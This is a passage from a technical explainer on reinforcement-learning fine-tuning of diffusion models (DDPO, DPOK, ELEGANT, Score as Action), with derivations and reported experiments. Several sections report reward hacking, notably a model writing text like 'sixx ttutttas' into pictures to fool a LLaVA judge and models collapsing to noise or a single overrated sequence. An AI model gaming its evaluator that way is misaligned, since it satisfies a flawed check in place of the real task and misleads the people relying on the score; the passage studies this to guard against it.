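Training shifts each step's mean towards the noise sampled at that step, in proportion to the reward. A single image is a very poor guide to how the means should change, since most of its noise had nothing to do with the reward. The irrelevant parts cancel only when the shifts are averaged over many images.

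Some of the variance in the gradient estimate is easy to avoid. In a one-step model whose "image" is a single number $x=\mu+\epsilon$, with $\mu=0$, standard normal $\epsilon$ and reward $x$, the estimated gradient with respect to $\mu$ is $x\epsilon=\epsilon^2$, which has mean 1 and variance 2. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the tilted distribution. The estimate becomes $\epsilon^2+5\epsilon$, which still has mean 1, but its variance rises to 27.

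DDPO therefore keeps a running record of the rewards for each prompt. It subtracts their mean from each picture's reward and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the advantage $A$, which is positive for pictures that score above the prompt's mean and negative for those that score below it. Normalizing each prompt separately also removes the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves in each prompt's scores.

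### Importance weights and clipping

The formula above holds for images that the current model has just made. After one update of the weights, those images come from a slightly outdated model, and replacing them is expensive. The simpler version of DDPO replaces them anyway. The better-performing version reuses each batch for several updates and corrects for the mismatch with the ratio

$$\rho_k(\theta)=\frac{p_\theta(x_{k+1}\mid x_k,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{k+1}\mid x_k,c)} ,$$

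where $p_{\text{old}}$ belongs to the model that made the images. Training then increases the average of $\rho_k A$ over the stored steps. An exact correction would multiply the ratios along the path, so using one step's ratio by itself is only reasonable while the two models are close.

Left alone, this objective drives them apart, because it keeps growing as the ratio rises for good pictures. The remedy comes from PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for robots and video games. PPO maximises

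$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_k A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_k,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\Big],$$

where the clip function replaces values outside the given range with the nearest end of the range. Suppose $A=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$. Once the ratio passes 1.2, the objective stays at 2.4, so the gradient is zero and this step stops influencing the update. If the ratio has instead fallen to 0.7, the minimum selects the unclipped value of 1.4, and the gradient still pulls the ratio back up. Clipping thus removes the incentive to go too far in a favourable direction without hiding a change for the worse.

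On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 without clipping, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. DDPO and DPOK both use a far narrower range for diffusion training, with $\varepsilon=0.0001$.

### One round of training

With the settings that Black and colleagues used, a round of DDPO goes as follows.

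1. The current model generates 256 images in 50 steps each. The computer stores every intermediate image and the log density of every step, 12,800 steps in all.
2. The reward function scores the 256 finished images.
3. The computer converts each reward into an advantage, using the record for that prompt. All 50 steps of an image get the same advantage, whichever of them made the picture good or bad.
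4. For the stored steps, the network predicts the means again with its current weights. This gives the ratios, the clipped objective and its gradient, and the optimiser adjusts the weights. It makes four such updates per round.
5. The updated model generates a new batch.

Training of this kind is called online, because the images always come from a recent version of the model.

### Four rewards and a comparison with reward-weighted regression

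Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on four rewards. Two depend only on the image's file size after JPEG compression, with one favouring small files and the other large ones. The third comes from the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network trained on human ratings of pictures. For the fourth, the vision-language model LLaVA describes the image, and BERTScore, a text-similarity measure, compares the description with the prompt. Most prompts only named an animal, but those for the LLaVA reward described one of 45 animals washing dishes, playing chess or riding a bike.

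For comparison, they used reward-weighted regression, which treats generated pictures as ordinary training data and gives the better ones more weight:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[w(r)\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2\big],$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction and the weight $w$ rises with the reward. This approach has some appeal. If all the pictures come from the pretrained model and $w=e^{r/\alpha}$, then maximising the weighted likelihood gives exactly the tilted distribution.

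*Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (Black, 2023), a blog post on the same work, explains why reward-weighted regression did worse than DDPO in practice. Reward-weighted regression only approximately maximises the reward, and its denoising loss only approximates the picture's likelihood, whereas DDPO uses exact step probabilities. In tests of two versions of each method on three of the rewards, DDPO did better every time. These tests measured only reward, so they show that DDPO is better at optimising reward, not that it makes better pictures.

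Training on the rewards changed the pictures in unintended ways. The aesthetic reward led to minimalist black-and-white line drawings. Black notes in a footnote that the aesthetic predictor was "not exactly… correct" because of a problem with number formats and its image encoder, so the drawings may not reflect how it would score images if it worked correctly. The LLaVA reward pushed pictures towards a cartoon style. Black guesses that the original training data mostly showed animals doing human things in cartoons, which made a cartoon style the easiest way to match the prompt. The improvements carried over to animals and activities absent from the training prompts and, to a lesser extent, to everyday objects.

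With enough training, all four rewards led the model to destroy any meaningful content. The reward for large files led it to produce noise, which is about the hardest thing to compress. Black and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, again with LLaVA as the judge. The model learned to write something like the number into the picture, in one case "sixx ttutttas", instead of drawing that many animals, and this was enough to fool LLaVA. The shortcut worked because LLaVA can read text in images, and the optimiser found it without access to LLaVA's inner workings.

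DDPO's objective contains no KL penalty, so the only protection against such results is to stop training early. In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained DDPO for longer on the aesthetic predictor, with 45 animal names as prompts, and the model ended up making similar pictures for every prompt. The aesthetic predictor looks only at the image, so ignoring the prompt did not lower the reward.

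### DPOK: a penalty and a human-preference reward

Fan and colleagues wanted to avoid such damage from the start. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with ImageReward as the reward. They used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They also added the usual step-by-step KL penalty to the reward term.

DPOK only approximately maximises the objective it starts from. A change at one step affects the penalties at all later steps because it changes the images that reach them. Fan and colleagues left this effect out of the gradient to save computation and found that training still worked well.

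DPOK's penalty is also weak. DPOK multiplied the reward by 10 and the penalty by 0.01, which is equivalent to $\alpha=0.001$ in the usual objective. At that value, a picture's odds relative to one that scores just 0.01 lower are multiplied by $e^{10}$, so the tilted distribution would contain almost only top-scoring pictures. Even so, the penalty visibly improved the pictures in the short run on "A green colored rabbit". Training without it produced over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes, while training with it gave high ImageReward and aesthetic scores. The results might have been worse after a much longer run.

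For their main comparison, Fan and colleagues trained a separate model on each of four prompts. The green rabbit tested colour, and the other three tested combining objects (a cat with a dog), counting (four wolves in a park) and location (a dog on the moon). DPOK generated 20,000 images per prompt during training. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which used a reward-weighted loss and its own KL penalty on 20,000 images generated beforehand by the original model. Both methods raised the ImageReward score, and DPOK raised it more on every prompt. Supervised fine-tuning produced lower aesthetic scores than DPOK, and sometimes lower than the original model. The aesthetic score was a held-out reward, meaning that it was used to evaluate the trained models but not to train them.

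Eight people then compared 160 pictures from each method, shown in unlabelled sets of four made from the same random seeds. They chose which set fit the prompt better and which had better image quality, and preferred DPOK's pictures on both counts. This is stronger evidence than the ImageReward scores, because DPOK had optimised ImageReward directly. But the test was small, and each model generated pictures only for the one prompt it had been trained on.

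Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to online training. Supervised fine-tuning can only imitate the best of a fixed set of pictures, while DPOK keeps generating and scoring new ones as it improves. Deng and colleagues found support for this with a different algorithm, PRDP, which learns to predict the difference in reward between two pictures. Given the same number of reward evaluations, the online version of PRDP matched the offline version's final result after about a tenth of the training and kept improving.

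Another experiment used the prompt "Four roses". The original model often drew whiskey, because Four Roses is also a whiskey brand. After training, it drew flowers, and the average ImageReward rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

Gains were smaller when DPOK trained one model on many prompts. With 104 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs, ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55. With 183 prompts from DrawBench, a test set for image generators, it rose from 0.13 to 0.58. Aesthetic scores rose by 0.04 in both cases. These runs used 50,000 images, larger batches and an additional network that estimates a value function, the expected reward from a partly denoised image. Subtracting this estimate from the reward makes the gradient less noisy. On the single prompt "A dog on the moon", doing so raised the final ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51, so noise was a large part of what limited DPOK.

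### Noisy gradients

The trouble gets worse with more varied prompts. Deng and colleagues trained DDPO on 45 animal prompts and then on more than 100,000 prompts from Human Preference Dataset v2, the dataset used to train HPSv2. They used HPSv2 and PickScore as rewards in separate runs. The table gives the average reward on training prompts.

| Reward model | Training prompts | Original model | After DDPO |
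|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 45 | 0.2855 | 0.3398 |
| HPSv2 | Over 100,000 | 0.2685 | 0.2464 |
| PickScore | 45 | 0.2179 | 0.2664 |
| PickScore | Over 100,000 | 0.2092 | 0.2032 |

In the large runs, DDPO ended up worse than the model it started from and produced irrelevant pictures or plain noise. Each run had 1,000 rounds of 64 prompts, so the average prompt came up less than once, too rarely for a running record of its rewards to be much use.

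Deng and colleagues had little reason to tune DDPO well, because they were promoting a rival method. But *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), which also proposes an alternative, describes a similar failure with Stable Diffusion 2 and only 1,600 prompts. Many ratios reached the edge of the clipping range, where they contribute no gradient, and the reward fell. Adding a KL penalty helped only slightly, if at all. Fan and colleagues, who had no motive to make the approach look bad, also say that training on multiple prompts takes longer and needs more tuning.

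Some of the noise comes from using step probabilities at all, as Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, showed. In ordinary pretraining, the network sees a noisy image and learns from the clean picture behind it. In DDPO it learns from the next image in the chain, which still contains noise. Xue and colleagues proved that, apart from the error of taking finite steps, making the chain's steps more probable amounts to ordinary denoising training with this noisier target. The target is right on average, but it varies more. For a flow model with $a_t=t$ and $b_t=1-t$, moving from time $t$ to a later time $u$, the extra variance in each number of the target score is

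$$\kappa=\frac{t^2(1-u)^2}{(1-t)^2\left[(1-t)^2u^2-(1-u)^2t^2\right]} .$$

Halfway through a chain of 50 equal steps, $t=0.5$ and $u=0.52$, so $\kappa\approx23$. With a clean target, the variance is on average at most $1/(1-t)^2=4$, so DDPO's target has at least 6.7 times as much variance. Halving the step length roughly doubles $\kappa$, but it also doubles the number of steps to average over.

Xue and colleagues tested the effect of noisy targets without any reward by pretraining small image models on them. The models still improved but took substantially longer to reach a given quality. Their own method uses the ordinary denoising loss with clean pictures, weighted by the advantage. This is close to reward-weighted regression, except that bad pictures get negative weights, which push the network away from them. The loss was evidently not the whole reason reward-weighted regression did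 worse than DDPO in 2023.

### A step grid fixed in advance

DDPO's other weakness is that it defines an action as producing the next image, which depends on the number of denoising steps. With 50 steps, the policy consists of 50 Gaussian distributions, each with a mean and a noise level suited to that step length. With 100 steps, the states, actions and probabilities are all different. The network accepts any time as input, so the trained model will run on a different set of time steps, but training has only rewarded images made with the original set.

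The improvement from DDPO does not carry over completely to samplers and step counts that were not used in training. *Steerable Scene Generation with Post Training and Inference-Time Search* (2025) used DDPO to train a diffusion model that arranges objects into scenes, with the number of objects as the reward. Training used 100 to 150 denoising steps. Generating with 200 steps, or with 1,000 steps of a different sampler, gave better results than the pretrained model but worse results than the training setup. *Score as Action* (2025), which develops a continuous-time alternative, reports the same kind of drop for images.

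DDPO also needs a density for every step, so it has to generate its training images with a noisy sampler, even where a noise-free one would produce good pictures in fewer steps. The loss used by Xue and colleagues depends only on the finished picture, so it allows either kind of sampler, and in their tests both led to very similar rewards.

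## Fine-tuning as continuous-time control: ELEGANT

DDPO and DPOK divide generation into steps before deriving their training rules. ELEGANT, which Uehara and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead starts from the SDE and treats preference training as a problem in stochastic control, the mathematics of steering random processes. It aims to make the fine-tuned model sample from the tilted distribution.

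When the reward has a known maximum $r_{\max}$, one can sample from the tilted distribution without training by generating pictures with the pretrained model and keeping each one with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\alpha}$. *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control* (Tang, 2024), a rigorous treatment of the theory behind ELEGANT, gives the average number of pictures generated for each one kept as $e^{r_{\max}/\alpha}/Z$. For the plain and glossy pictures at $\alpha=0.5$, this number is 8.6. If only one picture in a million had the top reward, a weak penalty could push it close to a million. Control is meant to produce a picture from the same distribution in a single run.

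### Adding a control to the drift

Write the pretrained model as

$$dX_t=f(X_t,t)\,dt+\sigma(t)\,dW_t ,\qquad X_0\sim p_0 ,$$

where $f$ is the drift and $p_0$ the distribution of the starting noise. The prompt stays fixed throughout, so the formulas omit it. ELEGANT adds a control $u$ to the drift and also allows a new starting distribution $\nu$:

$$dX_t=\left[f(X_t,t)+u(X_t,t)\right]dt+\sigma(t)\,dW_t ,\qquad X_0\sim\nu .$$

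The control is a push that depends on the time and the current noisy image. Training looks for the $u$ and $\nu$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(X_T)-\alpha\int_0^T\frac{\lVert u(X_t,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma(t)^2}\,dt\right]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,p_0) .$$

(The main formula in Uehara and colleagues' paper has $\alpha/2$ in front of the last term. This is a slip, since their own proof and Tang's version both have $\alpha$.)

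The integral is the sum of the KL penalties at each step, in the limit of short steps. Over a step of length $h$, the control moves the mean of the next image by $uh$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2h$, so the penalty for that step is $\lVert uh\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2h)=\lVert u\rVert^2h/(2\sigma^2)$.

Girsanov's theorem gives the same result without any steps. It compares the probability of one and the same path under two SDEs that have equal noise but different drifts. When both start from the same noise, the logarithm of the ratio is

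$$\int_0^T\frac{u}{\sigma}\cdot dW_t+\int_0^T\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\,dt ,$$

where $W_t$ is the noise in the controlled process. Suppose somebody watches a controlled path and believes that the pretrained model made it. They have to put every push down to a lucky run of noise, which becomes harder to believe as the push grows relative to the noise. The first integral is zero on average, because the noise at each instant is independent of everything before it, including the push. The second integral is the charge in the objective. Since the average log ratio is by definition a KL divergence, the charge for the control and the charge for the starting noise add up to the KL divergence between whole paths.

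The penalty for changing the drift becomes infinite where $\sigma=0$, because no sample of the noise could then produce the same change. Uehara and colleagues therefore exclude flow models that follow a pure ODE.

### Whole paths and finished pictures

The divergence between whole paths is an upper bound on the divergence between finished pictures. The gap between them is the last term in

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths})=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}})+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths that end in }x)\big] ,$$

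where that term compares how the two models arrive at the same picture.

The one-number "images" from the first section show the difference. With $\sigma^2=2$, the process $dX_t=-X_t\,dt+\sqrt2\,dW_t$ runs from time 0 to 1, and the finished numbers follow a standard Gaussian. If the reward is $r(x)=x$ and $\alpha=1$, the tilted distribution is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and its KL divergence from the pretrained distribution is 0.5. A constant push of 1.58 produces exactly this distribution, but its path divergence is 0.63. The extra 0.13 comes from differences in the paths taken to the same finished numbers.

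At the optimum, this extra penalty disappears. If each path of the pretrained model is reweighted by $e^{r(X_T)/\alpha}/Z$, where $r(X_T)$ is the reward of the picture it ends in, the finished pictures follow the tilted distribution. Paths that end in the same picture get the same weight, so their relative frequencies do not change and the last term is zero. This process is optimal because it maximises the picture objective with no extra penalty. Training to the optimum therefore changes how often each picture appears, but not how it emerges from noise. Passaro and colleagues' objection that the path penalty is too large applies to models that have not reached the optimum, and in practice no model reaches it.

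### The value function and the best push

It remains to find a control that produces these reweighted paths. Let $v(x,t)$ be the value function, the largest expected reward, minus the charges still to come, that any control can achieve from the noisy image $x$ at time $t$. Over a short time $h$, a push $u$ costs $\alpha\lVert u\rVert^2h/(2\sigma^2)$. Meanwhile the value changes on average by $h$ times $\partial_tv+(f+u)\cdot\nabla v+\tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta v$, where the last term comes from the noise spreading the image over a curved function. For the best push, gain and cost balance exactly:

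$$\max_u\left\{\partial_tv+(f+u)\cdot\nabla v+\tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta v-\frac{\alpha\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right\}=0 .$$

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. The expression in braces is quadratic in $u$ and has its maximum at

$$u^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha}\nabla v .$$

Putting $u^*$ back leaves a term in $\lVert\nabla v\rVert^2$, which makes the equation hard to solve directly. The substitution $\varphi=e^{v/\alpha}$ cancels this term and leaves

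$$\partial_t\varphi+f\cdot\nabla\varphi+\tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta\varphi=0 .$$

The control has dropped out. The left side is now the average rate at which $\varphi$ changes along paths of the pretrained model, so the average of $\varphi$ stays constant along them. At the end $v=r$, which gives the Feynman–Kac formula

$$e^{v(x,t)/\alpha}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{pre}}\big[e^{r(X_T)/\alpha}\,\big|\,X_t=x\big] ,$$

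and with it the best push,

$$u^*(x,t)=\sigma(t)^2\,\nabla_x\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{pre}}\big[e^{r(X_T)/\alpha}\,\big|\,X_t=x\big] .$$

Both formulas involve only the pretrained model, so one could find the value of a half-finished picture by completing it many times with that model and averaging $e^{r/\alpha}$. But doing this at every step would be far too slow.

Suppose a noisy image has a chance $q$ of becoming glossy if the pretrained model finishes denoising it. With a reward of 2 for glossy images, 0 for others, and $\alpha=1$, the noisy image's value is $\log(1-q+e^2q)$. For $q=0.1$ this is 0.49, which equals the mean reward of 0.90 minus the divergence of 0.41 in the first section's table. For $q=0.5$ it is 1.43. The control pushes towards noisy images that are more likely to become glossy, and does nothing once the outcome is settled.

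The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same results in discrete time, for a chain of steps. The value then satisfies $e^{v_k/\alpha}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{pre}}[e^{v_{k+1}/\alpha}\mid x_k]$, and the optimal chain also reaches the tilted distribution.

Continuous time simplifies the form of the solution. In a discrete chain, the best step is the pretrained Gaussian reweighted by $e^{v/\alpha}$. The result is generally no longer Gaussian, so a network that only predicts the mean cannot match it exactly. As the steps shrink, $v$ becomes nearly linear over the range of a single step. Reweighting a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function only moves its mean, so in the limit it is enough to change the drift.

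### Why the reward's gradient is the wrong push

At the last moment $v=r$, so the best push is $\sigma^2\nabla r/\alpha$. Uehara and colleagues warn against using the same push at earlier times. For finished images, the score of the tilted distribution is the pretrained score plus $\nabla r/\alpha$. Under the best control, however, the noisy images at time $t$ have density $p_t(x)\,e^{v(x,t)/\alpha}/Z$, so the correct addition to the score is $\nabla v/\alpha$, which equals $\nabla r/\alpha$ only at the end. Reward models are also trained on finished images, so their output on a half-noisy one may mean very little.

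Even when a reward makes sense everywhere, its gradient is the wrong push. In the one-number example, the best push is $2e^{-(1-t)}$, which grows from 0.74 at the start to 2 at the end. Early pushes have less effect on the final number because the drift pulls it back towards zero. The reward's gradient is 2 at every time, so using it as the push moves the mean to 1.26 instead of 1.

A common compromise is to follow the gradient of the expected reward, $\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha}\nabla_x\mathbb{E}_{\text{pre}}[r(X_T)\mid X_t=x]$, which amounts to swapping the logarithm and the expectation in the formula for $u^*$. This closely resembles classifier guidance, an older technique that steers generation with the gradient of a separately trained network. Tang writes that it is unclear how good the approximation is in general. For the glossy pictures at $\alpha=1$, the approximate control is about half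 as strong as it should be when a good outcome is still unlikely ($q=0.1$), and about twice as strong as it should be when one is nearly certain ($q=0.9$).

### Relearning the starting noise

If the starting noise keeps its old distribution, the best control still falls short of the tilted distribution. It can only reweight the pictures reachable from each starting point. Starting points that tend to lead to good pictures remain exactly as common as before. In the one-number example, the best push on its own moves the mean to 0.86. The rest has to come from a new starting distribution,

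$$\nu^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{v(x,0)/\alpha} ,$$

which here is a Gaussian with mean 0.37. This adds the missing 0.14. The charges are 0.43 for the push and 0.07 for the new start, which together make 0.5, exactly the divergence between the finished distributions.

The missing share in this example is the square of the correlation between start and finish. With $\sigma^2=8$ it would be 0.0003, and with no noise it would be the entire shift. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues later used this dependence on the noise level for a simpler fix, a memoryless noise schedule that makes the finished picture independent of the starting noise.

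ELEGANT instead learns the new starting distribution in three stages, the first of which estimates $v(x,0)$. The pretrained model generates pictures, and a network learns to predict each picture's reward from its starting noise. According to the Feynman–Kac formula, the network should predict $e^{r/\alpha}$, but these numbers become unmanageable when $\alpha$ is small, so Uehara and colleagues recommend predicting $r$ itself. This shortcut is exact, up to a constant, only if the random part of the reward has the same distribution for every starting point. Suppose two starting points have a 10% and a 90% chance of leading to a glossy picture. At $\alpha=0.5$, the correct formula multiplies the odds of using the better one by 7.7, and the shortcut by 24.5. Uehara and colleagues also describe a more careful version that runs the pretrained model several times from each starting point and averages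 $e^{r/\alpha}$.

The second stage trains a generator for the new starting noise. The ideal distribution may have several peaks, which a single Gaussian would represent badly, so the generator is another SDE that runs from time $-T$ to 0. It begins at a fixed point, and without a control its noise would turn that point into ordinary Gaussian starting noise. Training adds a control that maximises the estimated value at time 0 minus the usual penalty. The theory above applies with $v(x,0)$ in place of the reward. Because this SDE begins at a single point, it has no starting distribution to relearn.

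In the third stage, ELEGANT draws starting noise from this generator and trains the main control $u$ on the actual reward. Generating an image then requires running both SDEs in turn. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that this approach only shifts the difficulty to the starting noise and requires an extra model.

ELEGANT trains each control by simulating the SDE in short steps, adding up the penalty along the way, and differentiating the final reward minus the total penalty through every step. Fan and colleagues had rejected this approach for DPOK because of its memory use. Uehara and colleagues made it fit in memory by training only LoRA weights and recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. In practice, ELEGANT also trains a discrete chain of 50 steps for images, although its objective and the form of its solution come from continuous time.

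### When the theory holds

Tang states several assumptions behind the derivation. One is that the average of $e^{r/\alpha}$ under the pretrained model is finite, since otherwise the tilted distribution does not exist. If each image were a single number $x$ drawn from a standard Gaussian and the reward were $x^2$, this condition would fail for every $\alpha\le2$. It holds for real images because their pixel values lie in a fixed range, so a continuous reward model gives them bounded scores.

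The control must also be moderate enough that the first integral in Girsanov's theorem averages to zero. One sufficient condition, due to Novikov, is that the average of $\exp\left(\int_0^T\lVert u\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)\,dt\right)$ is finite. Finally, the equation for the value function must have a smooth solution. Tang proves that such a solution, if it exists and its control is moderate enough, is the value function, but leaves open when one exists. *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2024) answers this question for its own version of the control problem, which builds on DDPM. It proves that the solution is well behaved and that an algorithm that repeatedly improves the control converges to it at a steady rate.

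A trained network only approximates the best control. Let $\eta^2$ be the largest mean squared error of the control at any time, and $D$ the KL divergence between the ideal and the learned starting noise. Tang shows that the probabilities the trained model and the tilted distribution assign to any set of pictures differ by at most

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\sqrt{\int_0^T\frac{dt}{\sigma(t)^2}}+\sqrt{\frac{D}{2}} .$$

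Errors in the control therefore matter more where noise is low. In the one-number example, using the best push with the old starting noise gives a bound of 0.18, while the true difference is 0.05.

Another of Tang's bounds, on how far the tilted distribution can be from the original training data, is less useful. Tang offers it as an explanation of reward collapse because it grows without limit as $\alpha\to0$, but a difference between probabilities can never exceed 1. For the glossy pictures at $\alpha=1$, the part of the bound due to the tilt is already 1.26, although the tilt changes the glossy share by only 0.35.

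Tang also considers replacing the KL penalty with an $f$-divergence, a family of measures of the form $\mathbb{E}_{\text{pre}}[F(p/p_{\text{pre}})]$ for a convex function $F$. The exact optimum is

$$p(x)=p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,(F')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(x)-\lambda}{\alpha}\right) ,$$

with $\lambda$ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. With the KL penalty, $\lambda$ becomes a simple normalising factor. For other divergences it stays tangled up with the reward, which makes the distribution hard to sample. Tang therefore drops $\lambda$ and normalises afterwards. The result is again a tilted distribution with a transformed reward, so all the control theory carries over.

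This substitute can make training work against its purpose. For the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped, it weights each picture by $p_{\text{pre}}(x)/r(x)$, so pictures with higher rewards become rarer. Suppose 10% of the pretrained model's pictures are glossy, with a reward of 3, and the rest are plain, with a reward of 1. The substitute reduces the glossy share to 3.6%, while the exact optimum for the same divergence at $\alpha=1$ raises it to 59%. Tang's 2024 paper contains no experiments, but a 2025 revision by Tang and Zhou added tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

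### DNA sequences with a known true reward

Nobody can look up the true reward for an image, so Uehara and colleagues also tested ELEGANT on DNA sequences of eight letters. Here the true reward is how strongly a human protein binds to the sequence, as recorded in a dataset of measurements. They trained a reward model on half of this dataset and used that model to fine-tune a diffusion model trained on the whole dataset.

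The paper compares ELEGANT with several other methods. "No KL" differentiates the reward through all the steps, without a penalty or a learned starting distribution. Two variants of "No KL" change only the later part of the chain, either the last fifth or a part chosen at random in each round. "PPO with KL" is DDPO with a KL penalty subtracted from the reward, using the same $\alpha$ of 0.01 as ELEGANT.

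| Method | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| No KL | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| No KL, random part of the chain | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| No KL, last fifth of the chain | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Classifier guidance | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PPO with KL | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 |

The three versions without a penalty have some of the lowest true rewards in the table, even though they look perfect by the learned reward. In a histogram of 1,000 samples from No KL, every sample was the same sequence, whose reward the reward model greatly overestimated. ELEGANT's learned reward was about 0.01 lower, but its true reward was 0.12 higher. PPO with KL had almost the same learned reward as ELEGANT, but its true reward was 0.04 lower, with a reported uncertainty of 0.01 on each figure.

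This is good evidence that a KL penalty limits over-optimisation when the reward model is wrong in places. The evidence for the rest of ELEGANT is weaker. The No KL baseline lacks both the penalty and the learned starting noise, and no comparison removes only the learned starting noise, so its contribution is unknown.

ELEGANT also seems to have ended up far from the tilted distribution. In a run with $\alpha=0.005$, Uehara and colleagues report a path divergence of 82 for ELEGANT and 110 for PPO with KL. There are only 65,536 possible sequences. If the pretrained model generates them about equally often, the best control could produce a single chosen sequence every time with a path divergence of $\log 65{,}536\approx11$. ELEGANT's output was more varied than that, yet its divergence was over seven times as large. Based on the paper's definition, the reported figure may leave out the factor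 of ½, but even 41 would be far too high. Most of the divergence apparently came from unusual paths to the finished sequences, which an optimal control would avoid in theory.

Variety also fell substantially. Two randomly chosen sequences differed by an average of 5.3 single-letter edits before training, 2.5 after ELEGANT and 2.2 after PPO with KL. On a second task, with fluorescent proteins of 237 units, ELEGANT again had a slightly higher learned reward than PPO with KL (0.98 against 0.96), and its path divergence was lower (32 against 95).

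### Aesthetic scores on Stable Diffusion

For images, Uehara and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the LAION aesthetic predictor. The training prompts were the names of 50 common animals. Each method except classifier guidance could score up to 12,800 pictures, the number DDPO uses in 50 rounds. They then generated pictures for prompts not used in training.

| Method | Penalty weight α | Aesthetic score | Path divergence |
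|---|---|---|---|
| No KL | 0 | 8.80 | 6.03 |
| ELEGANT | 1 | 8.62 | 0.34 |
| Classifier guidance | – | 6.41 | 5.99 |
| PPO with KL | 0.001 | 5.98 | 0.03 |

ELEGANT scored almost as high as No KL while staying much closer to the pretrained model. According to Uehara and colleagues, No KL stopped producing meaningful pictures around the tenth round, when its score was only about 7, so its later gains in score did not reflect better pictures. They describe ELEGANT's pictures as detailed and realistic, but this is their own judgement of examples, and they report neither human ratings nor a held-out reward for this test.

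PPO with a KL penalty moved the model less than ELEGANT did, even though its penalty was a thousand times weaker, so slow learning limited it much more than the penalty did. PPO without a penalty did better, but still worse than ELEGANT.

ELEGANT's speed is not evidence that continuous time helps, because discrete-time methods can use the same kind of gradients. PPO learns only the reward of each picture. ELEGANT also learns how the reward would change if any part of the picture changed, and it uses differentiation to pass this information back to every step. No KL uses the same gradients and reached a higher score than ELEGANT, and Uehara and colleagues say it is essentially the same as AlignProp and DRaFT, two earlier discrete-time methods. The tutorial's comparison of algorithms, which is set in discrete time, also lists differentiating through the reward as computationally efficient and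 PPO as not.

Comparing methods by the number of pictures scored also favors ELEGANT somewhat, because differentiating through 50 steps, the image decoder and the reward model takes more computation and memory per picture than scoring alone. ELEGANT requires a reward with a usable gradient, which rules out a judge that outputs only text. A fairer test of continuous time would compare two methods that both learn from reward values alone. *Score as Action* makes this possible by treating the score function as the action in continuous-time reinforcement learning.

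## Reinforcement learning in continuous time: Score as Action

DDPO needs only reward values but ties training to a fixed number of denoising steps. ELEGANT's training rule is derived in continuous time but requires the reward's gradient. *Score as Action* aims to avoid both restrictions with a policy gradient derived for the SDE. It comes from a group, mostly at Columbia University, that includes Tang. Zhao, Chen and colleagues first set out the theory, without experiments, in *Scores as Actions* (2024). The 2025 version, published at the ICML machine-learning conference, added a new value network and tests on images.

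### DDPO at other step counts

Zhao and colleagues first tested how much DDPO's gains depend on the number of denoising steps. They used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion v1.4 on a single prompt for 60 training steps, generating every picture in 50 denoising steps. The average ImageReward rose by 0.046 when the trained model generated in 50 steps, but by less than 0.016 in 100 steps, and the gain in 25 steps was also much smaller than in 50. Losing two thirds of the improvement at 100 steps is unexpected, because using more steps normally follows the generating SDE more closely.

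But these gains are all tiny compared with the standard deviation of ImageReward's scores, which is about 1, and with DPOK's increase of 1.64 in the average for "Four roses". The paper also gives no margin of error. If scores for the prompt had a standard deviation of 0.5, measuring the gap of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 10,000 independent pictures for each of the four averages. The similar drop in the study of scene arrangement makes the effect believable, but its size for images is uncertain.

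DDPO also has trouble with solvers such as Heun's method, which runs the network twice per step, so the next image no longer follows a simple Gaussian around a single prediction. Zhao and colleagues point out that a discrete-time method would then have to solve a large system of equations at every step.

### The score as the action

DDPO's action is the next image, which depends on the step length. The score at a given time does not, because it describes the noisy images at that time, however the sampler got there. *Score as Action* therefore makes the score the action. With DDPM's noise level, the generating SDE becomes

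$$dX_t=\left[\tfrac12\sigma(t)^2X_t+\sigma(t)^2a_t\right]dt+\sigma(t)\,dW_t ,$$

where the action $a_t$ takes the place of the score. Setting $a_t$ to the pretrained score $s_{\text{pre}}$ gives back the pretrained model. ELEGANT's control is the same quantity in different units, $u=\sigma^2(a-s_{\text{pre}})$, so its charge per unit of time becomes $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\sigma^2\lVert a-s_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2$.

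A policy gradient needs a probability density for each action. In DDPO, the sampler's own noise provides one. Here that noise belongs to the environment, so the policy has to add some of its own:

$$a_t\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(X_t,t,c),\,\Sigma_t\big).$$

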